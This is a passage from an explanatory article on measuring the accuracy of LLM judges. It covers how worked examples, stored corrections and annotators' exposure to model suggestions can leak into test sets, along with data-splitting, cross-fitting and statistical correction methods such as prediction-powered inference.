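Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured this problem in judges trained on other models' answers to hard maths problems. In all nine combinations of three judge models and three training methods, a judge trained on the answers of weaker, mostly older models was less accurate on the answers of stronger, mostly newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on the stronger models' answers instead raised accuracy on them in every case, by up to 7.6 points, so outdated examples were part of the problem, though stronger models' answers may also be harder to judge. Examples in a prompt may become outdated in the same way, but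 the study didn't test this.

The rated translations can also distort comparisons between companies. If they come from older versions of one company's system, they probably resemble the output of its new version more than a competitor's output. The judge could then be more accurate for one system than for the other, and Fiedler's biology test showed that such a difference can reverse a ranking.

### New answers and new questions

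Researchers who build programs to grade students' short written answers have separated these claims for years. Their benchmarks can test a grader on new answers to questions it trained on, on entirely new questions, or on new subjects. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) lists the tests that six public benchmarks offer. The table gives the number of answers in each.

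| Benchmark | Language | New answers to known questions | New questions | New subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALICE-LP | German | 2,695 | 3,096 | – |
| SciEntsBank | English | 540 | 733 | 4,562 |
| Beetle | English | 439 | 819 | – |
| ASAP-SAS | English | 5,224 | – | – |
| iSTUDIO | English | 653 | – | – |
| PT-ASAG | Portuguese | 366 | – | – |

Three of the six benchmarks don't test graders on new questions. A good score on one of these is enough for a school that reuses its questions every year, but not for an exam board that writes new ones. Sun and colleagues report results on new questions or subjects wherever a benchmark allows it, because these better test whether a grader generalizes. Their main comparison therefore doesn't show how much easier the known questions are.

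The study by Singh and colleagues does measure that difference, though for judges of maths answers rather than school graders. Each judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair. Some pairs contained new answers to questions from the judge's training, and others contained answers to questions it had never seen. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons. The average drop was about 5 points and the largest was 10.2. The largest judge, with 24 billion parameters, lost the most accuracy.

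Such a drop also roughly measures how much a test on known questions would overstate a judge's accuracy on new ones. The figure could be quite different for a prompted judge, because these judges learned the questions through training and the labels came from checkable answers instead of human verdicts.

A judge that has seen a question before may have learned its answer, including from a worked example in its prompt. If an example shows that people accepted "20 July 1969" for the Apollo question, and the judge then grades another answer to that question, the example also serves as a reference answer. Some of the benefit of same-question examples may therefore come from knowing the answer rather than learning how strict to be. In the finance study by Krumdick and colleagues, correct reference answers alone raised agreement considerably.

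Overlap between whole datasets can also make a judge look better than it is. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found that judges trained for the task could beat GPT-4 on test sets similar to their training data, but generalized less well. It attributes this to such judges working as classifiers for one particular task.

### Reading the test cases without their labels

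A careful team might hide the human labels but still read the test answers before writing its criteria. The closest evidence on whether this matters comes from models trained on a test set's text without its labels.

Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, ran such an experiment on 25 text classification tasks. Dubey trained one copy of a language model on the unlabelled text of the test set, and another on the same amount of other text from the same dataset. Dubey then trained both copies on the task with 50 or 100 labelled examples and evaluated them on the same test.

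Training on the other text raised accuracy by an average of 2 to 6 points compared with no extra training. Training on the test text instead of the other text changed average accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.5 points, depending on the model and the number of texts. The average effect on each task was less than 1 point in either direction. These results are for BERT and GPT-2, but the newer Mistral 7B, which classified the texts from a prompt without labelled examples, showed no inflation either.

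The finding depended on Dubey redrawing the data 20 to 100 times for each task. With a single draw per task, the analysis would have indicated a bias in one direction or the other nearly half the time.

This is reassuring about judge models that may have seen a benchmark's questions without the human verdicts. It is much weaker evidence about people. Dubey notes that the study didn't cover researchers who inspect the test text by hand and adapt their methods to it, and a person who reads an answer can often guess its label. In the trivia study by Thakur and colleagues, the human graders agreed so closely that anyone who read the answers carefully would know nearly all the labels without being told.

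Suppose the judge wrongly accepts answers with incomplete dates, and these answers are more common in the test set than elsewhere. If a team member notices them and adds a rule rejecting them, measured agreement will rise by more than true agreement, even though nobody looked at a label.

The risk is smaller when readers can't predict the labels. In Narayanan's study, experts and crowdworkers scored the same news summaries so differently that reading the summaries would reveal little about either group's ratings. Hiding the labels therefore gives weak protection on factual questions, where teams may feel safest, but works better on matters of taste.

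### Where published judges got their examples

Few studies make it easy to see how close a judge's examples were to its test cases. The following six do, so they are probably more careful than average. They are illustrations, not a survey. The table lists them roughly in order from the most distant examples to the closest.

| Study | Source of the examples | Closest link to a test case |
|---|---|---|
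| Ahmad and colleagues | Training data of a video question benchmark | Same dataset in one test, a different dataset in the other |
| Huang and colleagues | A separate validation set | Same dataset |
| Namazov and colleagues | Four other court documents | Same expert |
| Granqvist and colleagues | 20 of 30 questions rated by experts | Probably rephrasings of the same question |
| Finkelstein and colleagues | Ratings of other systems' translations | Same sentence and rater, sometimes the identical translation |
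| *PrivacyAlign* | Annotated responses to the same prompt | In one condition, the response being graded |

Ahmad and colleagues drew their examples from 35,653 training rows of the benchmark NExT-QA after removing duplicates, and used the same examples for a second benchmark. The judge's kappa was about equally low on both, so there is no sign that the NExT-QA examples helped it on that benchmark's test.

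The judge in the second row of the table is built from short programs that grade answers without calling a language model. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 of these programs. They held out 500 cases from each of five datasets. They put ten of these, drawn at random, into the prompt that produced the programs, and used the full 500 to adjust the programs' thresholds and choose which programs to keep.

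The researchers measured accuracy on up to 5,000 other cases from each dataset, and it averaged 78.1%. Any overfitting to the 500 cases would therefore make the programs worse without inflating this figure. But the test cases came from the same five datasets, so the figure doesn't show how accurate the programs would be on a new kind of question.

The term "held-out" would be accurate for the test cases in most of these studies, but it can mean that the judge had seen another dataset, another question or another answer to the same question.

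### Corrections that come back as examples

Overlap can also build up unintentionally. Suppose an evaluation tool saves every correction people make to a judge's verdicts, then retrieves the most similar corrections as worked examples when the judge grades a new answer. This is a sensible way to use human feedback, but it makes the corrected records useless for testing the judge.

Suppose a judge grades 200 answers and agrees with people on 160. A reviewer corrects the other 40, and the tool stores the corrections. The team then reruns the judge on the same 200 answers to see whether the corrections helped. For each of the 40, the most similar stored case is the answer itself, with the right verdict attached. If the judge copies that verdict 90% of the time and its other verdicts stay the same, it will agree with people on 196 answers. Measured agreement rises from 80% to 98%, even if the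 judge is no better on new answers.

The leak is large because the stored cases are all ones the judge got wrong. The same is true when a team picks its worked examples from the judge's mistakes.

Corrections can also inflate the judge's measured agreement before the tool reuses any of them. If the tool treats every uncorrected verdict as correct, each mistake the reviewer misses counts as agreement. A reviewer who caught only 20 of the 40 mistakes would make the judge's starting agreement look like 90%. Kleinkop and colleagues avoided both problems by using independent human scores for every turn and testing each prompt only on later turns.

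People can create the same overlap by hand. The tianpan.co blog post *The Eval Set Your Prompt Engineers Turned Into Production Few-Shots* describes a team whose engineers copied the best test cases into the product's prompt. The team's test scores rose by 6 to 12 points over three rounds of work. Soon after the next release, a customer asked an unfamiliar kind of question and got a worse answer than the product would have given six months earlier.

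The post is only an anecdote, since it doesn't name the team or give any data, and it concerns a product's prompt rather than a judge's. Its explanation for the mistake is still plausible. The test cases looked like the best examples available because the system used to get them wrong and someone had labelled them with great care.

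## How to keep the judge's examples apart from its test

A team can prevent most of these leaks by dividing its labelled cases before anyone writes a prompt and by keeping all the answers to a question in the same set. The human labels also have to be independent of the judge, because people who see its verdicts tend to copy them.

### Dividing 300 labelled answers

Suppose a team has human labels for 300 answers, three to each of 100 questions. It shuffles the questions and divides them like this:

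| Set | Questions | Answers | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example pool | 10 | 30 | Supplying worked examples |
| Development set | 40 | 120 | Comparing prompts |
| Test set | 50 | 150 | Measuring the finished judge |

The team runs the test only after it has chosen a prompt and frozen the wording, the examples, the judge model and its settings. It runs the test once with the finished prompt and once with a zero-shot prompt for comparison.

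If the team shuffled the answers instead of the questions, about 19% of the test answers would share a question with an answer in the example pool, and about 75% would share one with an answer in either the pool or the development set. A worked example could then reveal the correct answer to a test question. Splitting by answer is suitable only if the team will keep grading new answers to the same 100 questions. Rewordings of the same question should count as one question.

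With 150 test answers and 80% agreement, the standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 150), or about 3.3 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 74% to 86%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because a judge that misinterprets a question may misgrade all three answers to it. If errors on the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is 4.1 points. If the judge always grades all three correctly or all three incorrectly, the standard error is 5.7 points, the same as for a test of 50 answers.

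Fiedler handles this kind of dependence with a bootstrap that resamples whole units. Here the team would draw 50 test questions at random with replacement, keep each question's three answers together, and recalculate agreement. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

The comparison with the zero-shot prompt is more precise because both prompts grade the same answers. Suppose the finished prompt corrects 12 of the zero-shot prompt's wrong verdicts but gets 4 wrong that the zero-shot prompt got right. The gain is 5.3 points with a standard error of about 2.6. Even if the answers are independent, the confidence interval barely excludes zero. A test of this size will usually fail to detect a real gain of 2 or 3 points.

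*BiasTrace* (2026), a study of biased reasoning in language models, used a similar division on a smaller scale. It refined its definitions on 12 pilot cases, compared judges and prompts on 21 labelled cases, and tested the chosen judge on 86 others. With only 21 cases, a single verdict changes a judge's score by almost 5 percentage points, so a set this small can only distinguish prompts that perform very differently.

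### Cross-fitting when labels are scarce

A team with 90 labelled answers to 30 questions would have only 45 for testing if it set aside half, and a standard error of about 6 points. Cross-fitting lets it test on all 90. The team divides the questions into five groups, called folds, and then:

1. Leaves out one fold and builds a prompt from the other four, including the choice of wording and examples.
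2. Grades the left-out fold with that prompt.
3. Does the same for each of the other folds and calculates agreement over all 90 verdicts.

The judge never grades a case with a prompt built using that case, and the standard error falls to about 4.2 points. Zrnic and Candès (2023) found a similar benefit in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* when estimating deforestation in the Amazon from satellite images and a few hundred checked plots. Cross-fitting gave narrower and more stable confidence intervals than setting some labels aside to train the model.

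This approach requires five prompt searches instead of one, and the result applies to the method of building prompts rather than to any single prompt. The team will probably use a sixth prompt, built from all 90 answers, which nobody has tested on new cases. It should do about as well as the others if the method produces similar prompts each time. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) formally assumes this kind of stability. Few-shot judges may not satisfy that assumption, since their agreement can vary considerably with the examples drawn.

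Cross-fitting also doesn't prevent leakage through a person who has read all the cases. Someone who noticed a mistake in one fold can't forget it when writing the prompt that will be tested on that fold, so a program or a different person has to write each prompt. If the team tries 40 methods and reports the best cross-fitted score, that score again overstates agreement because it was chosen for being the highest. Cross-fitting doesn't help if the judge model was trained on the dataset or if the labels are wrong.

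A team may not need cross-fitting if its method has little freedom to fit the labels. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (2026) gives conditions for going without it, based on how complex the possible predictors are or how stable the fitting method is. Without cross-fitting, choosing between three fixed prompts is likely to be much safer than retrieving stored corrections.

### A leak in the corrected pass rate

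Leakage can also distort the score of the system being graded. The correction that Lee and colleagues recommend can be written as:

corrected pass rate = (raw pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 70% of a system's answers. It passes 90% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (its specificity). The corrected pass rate is (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), or 66.7%.

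Now suppose the team estimates specificity on its development set, which contains 40 incorrect answers. Without any special rules, the judge would reject 28 of them. The team has written narrow rules for six that the judge wrongly accepted, so the judge rejects 34 and its specificity appears to be 0.85. If the rules make no difference to new answers, the judge still passes 70% of those, and the correction gives (0.70 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1), or 73.3%. The corrected score is 6.7 percentage points too high, compared with 3.3 for the raw score.

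Leakage can lower the corrected pass rate as well as raise it. If it had raised the apparent sensitivity to 0.95 and left specificity unchanged, the corrected pass rate would have been 61.5%, about 5 points too low.

The denominator of the formula, called Youden's J, is 0.60 here. A smaller J magnifies errors more, so the correction is least reliable for weak judges. Applying one system's error rates to another misranked two models in Fiedler's biology test. It also increased the error on maths questions, where the models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points. One judge's raw scores put the better model 4.6 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 8.9 points behind.

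### What correction methods need from their labels

Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, corrects the score without estimating sensitivity and specificity. It measures how much the judge overscores the labelled answers and subtracts that from its pass rate on the unlabelled ones:

corrected pass rate = judge's pass rate on unlabelled answers − (judge's pass rate − human pass rate on labelled answers)

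Suppose people accept 80 of the 120 development answers. Without the leak, the judge would accept 84, which is 3.3 percentage points too many, and the corrected pass rate would again be 66.7%. With the leak, it accepts 78, and the corrected pass rate is 71.7%.

The method requires a judge that is independent of the labelled answers, so the labels used for the correction can't also be used to develop the prompt. *MEC* (2026) calls such reuse "double-dipping". Zrnic and Candès remove the restriction with cross-fitting, which splits the labelled answers into folds and builds a prompt for each fold from the other folds. Each prompt grades the fold it was built without, and all the prompts grade the unlabelled answers. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) also allows a single predictor fitted to all the labels to grade the unlabelled answers, which avoids running every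 prompt on them.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the system's failure rate and the judge's error rates together. It restricts the error rates to ranges calculated from the labelled answers, which makes the estimate less variable but can bias it if the true rates lie outside those ranges. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to about 30% when answers were also grouped by the judge's confidence.

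A leak can make these ranges exclude the true value. If the judge rejects 34 of 40 incorrect answers, the researchers' default range for specificity is roughly 0.77 to 0.90, but the true specificity in the example is 0.70.

All three methods need labels that are independent of the prompt, but they differ in how closely the labelled answers must resemble the ones being scored.

| Method | What the labelled answers must have in common with the answers being scored |
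|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference | They come from the same system and are a random sample of the same kind of answers. |
| Lee and colleagues | The judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both. The share of correct answers may differ. |
| Shen and colleagues | They are independent samples from the same system, and the judge's true error rates lie within the permitted ranges. |

The method of Lee and colleagues allows the share of correct answers to differ, so a team can choose to label more of whichever kind of answer causes the most uncertainty. But the method may be less precise than ignoring the judge. Suppose people label 150 answers, 100 of them correct, and the judge in the example grades an unlimited number of others. The next table gives the margins of error, calculated from the variance formulas of Lee and colleagues and of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge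 Evaluation* (2026). It includes *PPI++* (2023), a version of prediction-powered inference that gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±7.5 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity (Lee and colleagues) | ±9.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.5 points |
| *PPI++* | ±5.9 points |

Lee and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They tested seven judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for their method to beat human labels alone. Even in the most favourable case, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85% to be accurate enough.

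### The limit on label savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased correction method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

Dorner and colleagues first show that the judge can make each human label worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels, however many answers it grades, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. They then prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 whenever the judge's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the model's accuracy, so each label is worth at most two in that case.

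Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right. The judge rejects all 10 wrong answers but also 10 right ones, so it agrees with the correct verdicts 90% of the time, the same as the model's accuracy. Half of its rejections are mistakes, and only people can tell which ones. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones, ρ², is 0.44, so each human label combined with the judge's verdicts is worth 1.8 human labels used alone.

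The limit may not apply to a judge that a good reference answer makes more accurate than the model. But greater accuracy doesn't always greatly reduce the number of labels needed. The judge in the earlier example agrees with people on 83% of answers, while the system is right on 67%, but it makes 150 labels worth only about 242. In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, labels were worth more than double only when the best models judged much weaker ones. The proof doesn't cover the method of Shen and colleagues because that method accepts some bias.

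Some judges barely reduce the need for human ratings. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges' scores with workers' ratings of AI output for their occupations. The correlations were so low that an ideal linear correction could reduce the standard error by only about 4%. Calibrating the judges on separate folds brought their average bias close to zero, but replacing every score with a constant did the same.

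### The alternative annotator test

A team may also want to know whether a judge can replace a human grader. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 labelled cases. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the judge and that annotator agree with the others.

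Suppose two people reject "July 1969", a third accepts it, and the judge rejects it. When the test leaves out the third person, the judge matches both remaining people and the third person matches neither, so the judge wins. When it leaves out one of the people who rejected the answer, the judge and that person each match one of the two remaining people, so they tie.

For each annotator, the test calculates how often the judge did at least as well as the annotator, and vice versa. The judge beats the annotator if its rate is significantly higher than the annotator's rate minus a margin, which allows for the judge being cheaper. The suggested margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. A judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, after a correction for running several tests.

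A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it would replace. The judges failed on almost every dataset when the margin was below 0.05 and nearly always passed when it was above 0.3, so a team should choose the margin before it sees the results.

Worked examples helped on one of the datasets, a collection of rated news summaries. None of the judges passed without examples, but three of the four tested with four examples did. Calderon and colleagues think the examples made the judges' scores more like the human ones. People gave the summaries the top score for consistency 89% of the time, while most of the judges did so about 30% of the time.

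Anyone repeating this test should take the judge's examples from cases outside it. The examples show the annotators' majority verdict, and a judge that gives that verdict never does worse than the annotator left out. If the judge copied the verdict from an example that was also in the test, that case would count as a win or a tie for the judge.

### Human labels that don't copy the judge

Splitting the data keeps test labels out of the prompt, but the judge's verdicts can still influence those labels. This is likely when people label the test set by reviewing the judge's verdicts instead of grading the answers directly.

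Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how a model's suggestions affect people's labels in an experiment with 410 annotators. In the main part, people marked the themes in 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination, and some of them saw labels suggested by GPT-4. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who saw no suggestions, but the same output scored 0.79 against labels from people who saw its suggestions. Reviewing the suggestions didn't save time.

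Even expert annotators can be swayed by a model's suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts' agreement with GPT-4 rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its suggestions. Some of the suggestions may have reminded them of themes they would have missed, so not all of the increase is necessarily error. But labels made this way can't serve as an independent test of GPT-4. The effect could be smaller on factual questions, since even unassisted annotators often disagreed about the themes in this study.

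Dietz (2026) warns in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the errors compound when a team uses such labels to train or calibrate a judge. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* makes the same point about reusing reviewers' corrections as worked examples, since some of the judge's own verdicts then appear in the prompt as human ones.

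*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) describes a better procedure. An annotator labelled 400 claims in random order without seeing the judge's verdicts, its reasoning or the name of the model that made each claim. The annotator saw the same facts and task description as the judge. Kochelka and colleagues also hid the judge's scores and the models' names when they labelled their data.

One problem with independent grading is that people often refine their criteria as they see more answers. A team can reduce this problem by using a few pilot cases to settle the criteria, as *BiasTrace* did, and by regrading earlier answers if the criteria change later.

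### When to replace the test set

Once a team changes the prompt because of a test result, it should treat that test set as development data and label new questions for the next test. It also needs a new test if the old cases have entered the judge's prompt or training data. Changing the judge model doesn't require new labels, because the team can run the new model on the existing test. But if the team tries several models and keeps the one with the best score, it is again using test results to choose the judge.

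Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) recommend in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that human labels be collected regularly on new topics, because a judge's lower performance on them may be a sign of overfitting or memorization. Small samples reveal only large drops. With 150 old answers and 150 new ones, the difference in performance has a standard error of at least 4.6 points, so a drop of less than about 9 points could easily be chance.

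New labels are also needed when developers use the judge to improve the systems it grades. Dietz and colleagues studied 60 search systems from a 2024 competition. Rankings by a judge called Umbrela had a correlation of 0.84 with rankings based on human labels, but this fell to 0.63 after the researchers used Umbrela to reorder each system's search results. Twelve systems then scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels. Reordering had improved the systems by human standards, but Umbrela greatly overrated them.

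### What to report

A report on a task-specific judge should state:

- where the worked examples came from, and whether they share questions, annotators or a source dataset with the test cases
- how many prompts the team or its optimizer tried, and which labels it used to compare them
- the zero-shot agreement of the same judge on the same test set
- the average and spread of agreement over several draws of examples
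- the finished judge's agreement on the test set, with the number of labelled cases and a 95% interval that allows for several answers to the same question
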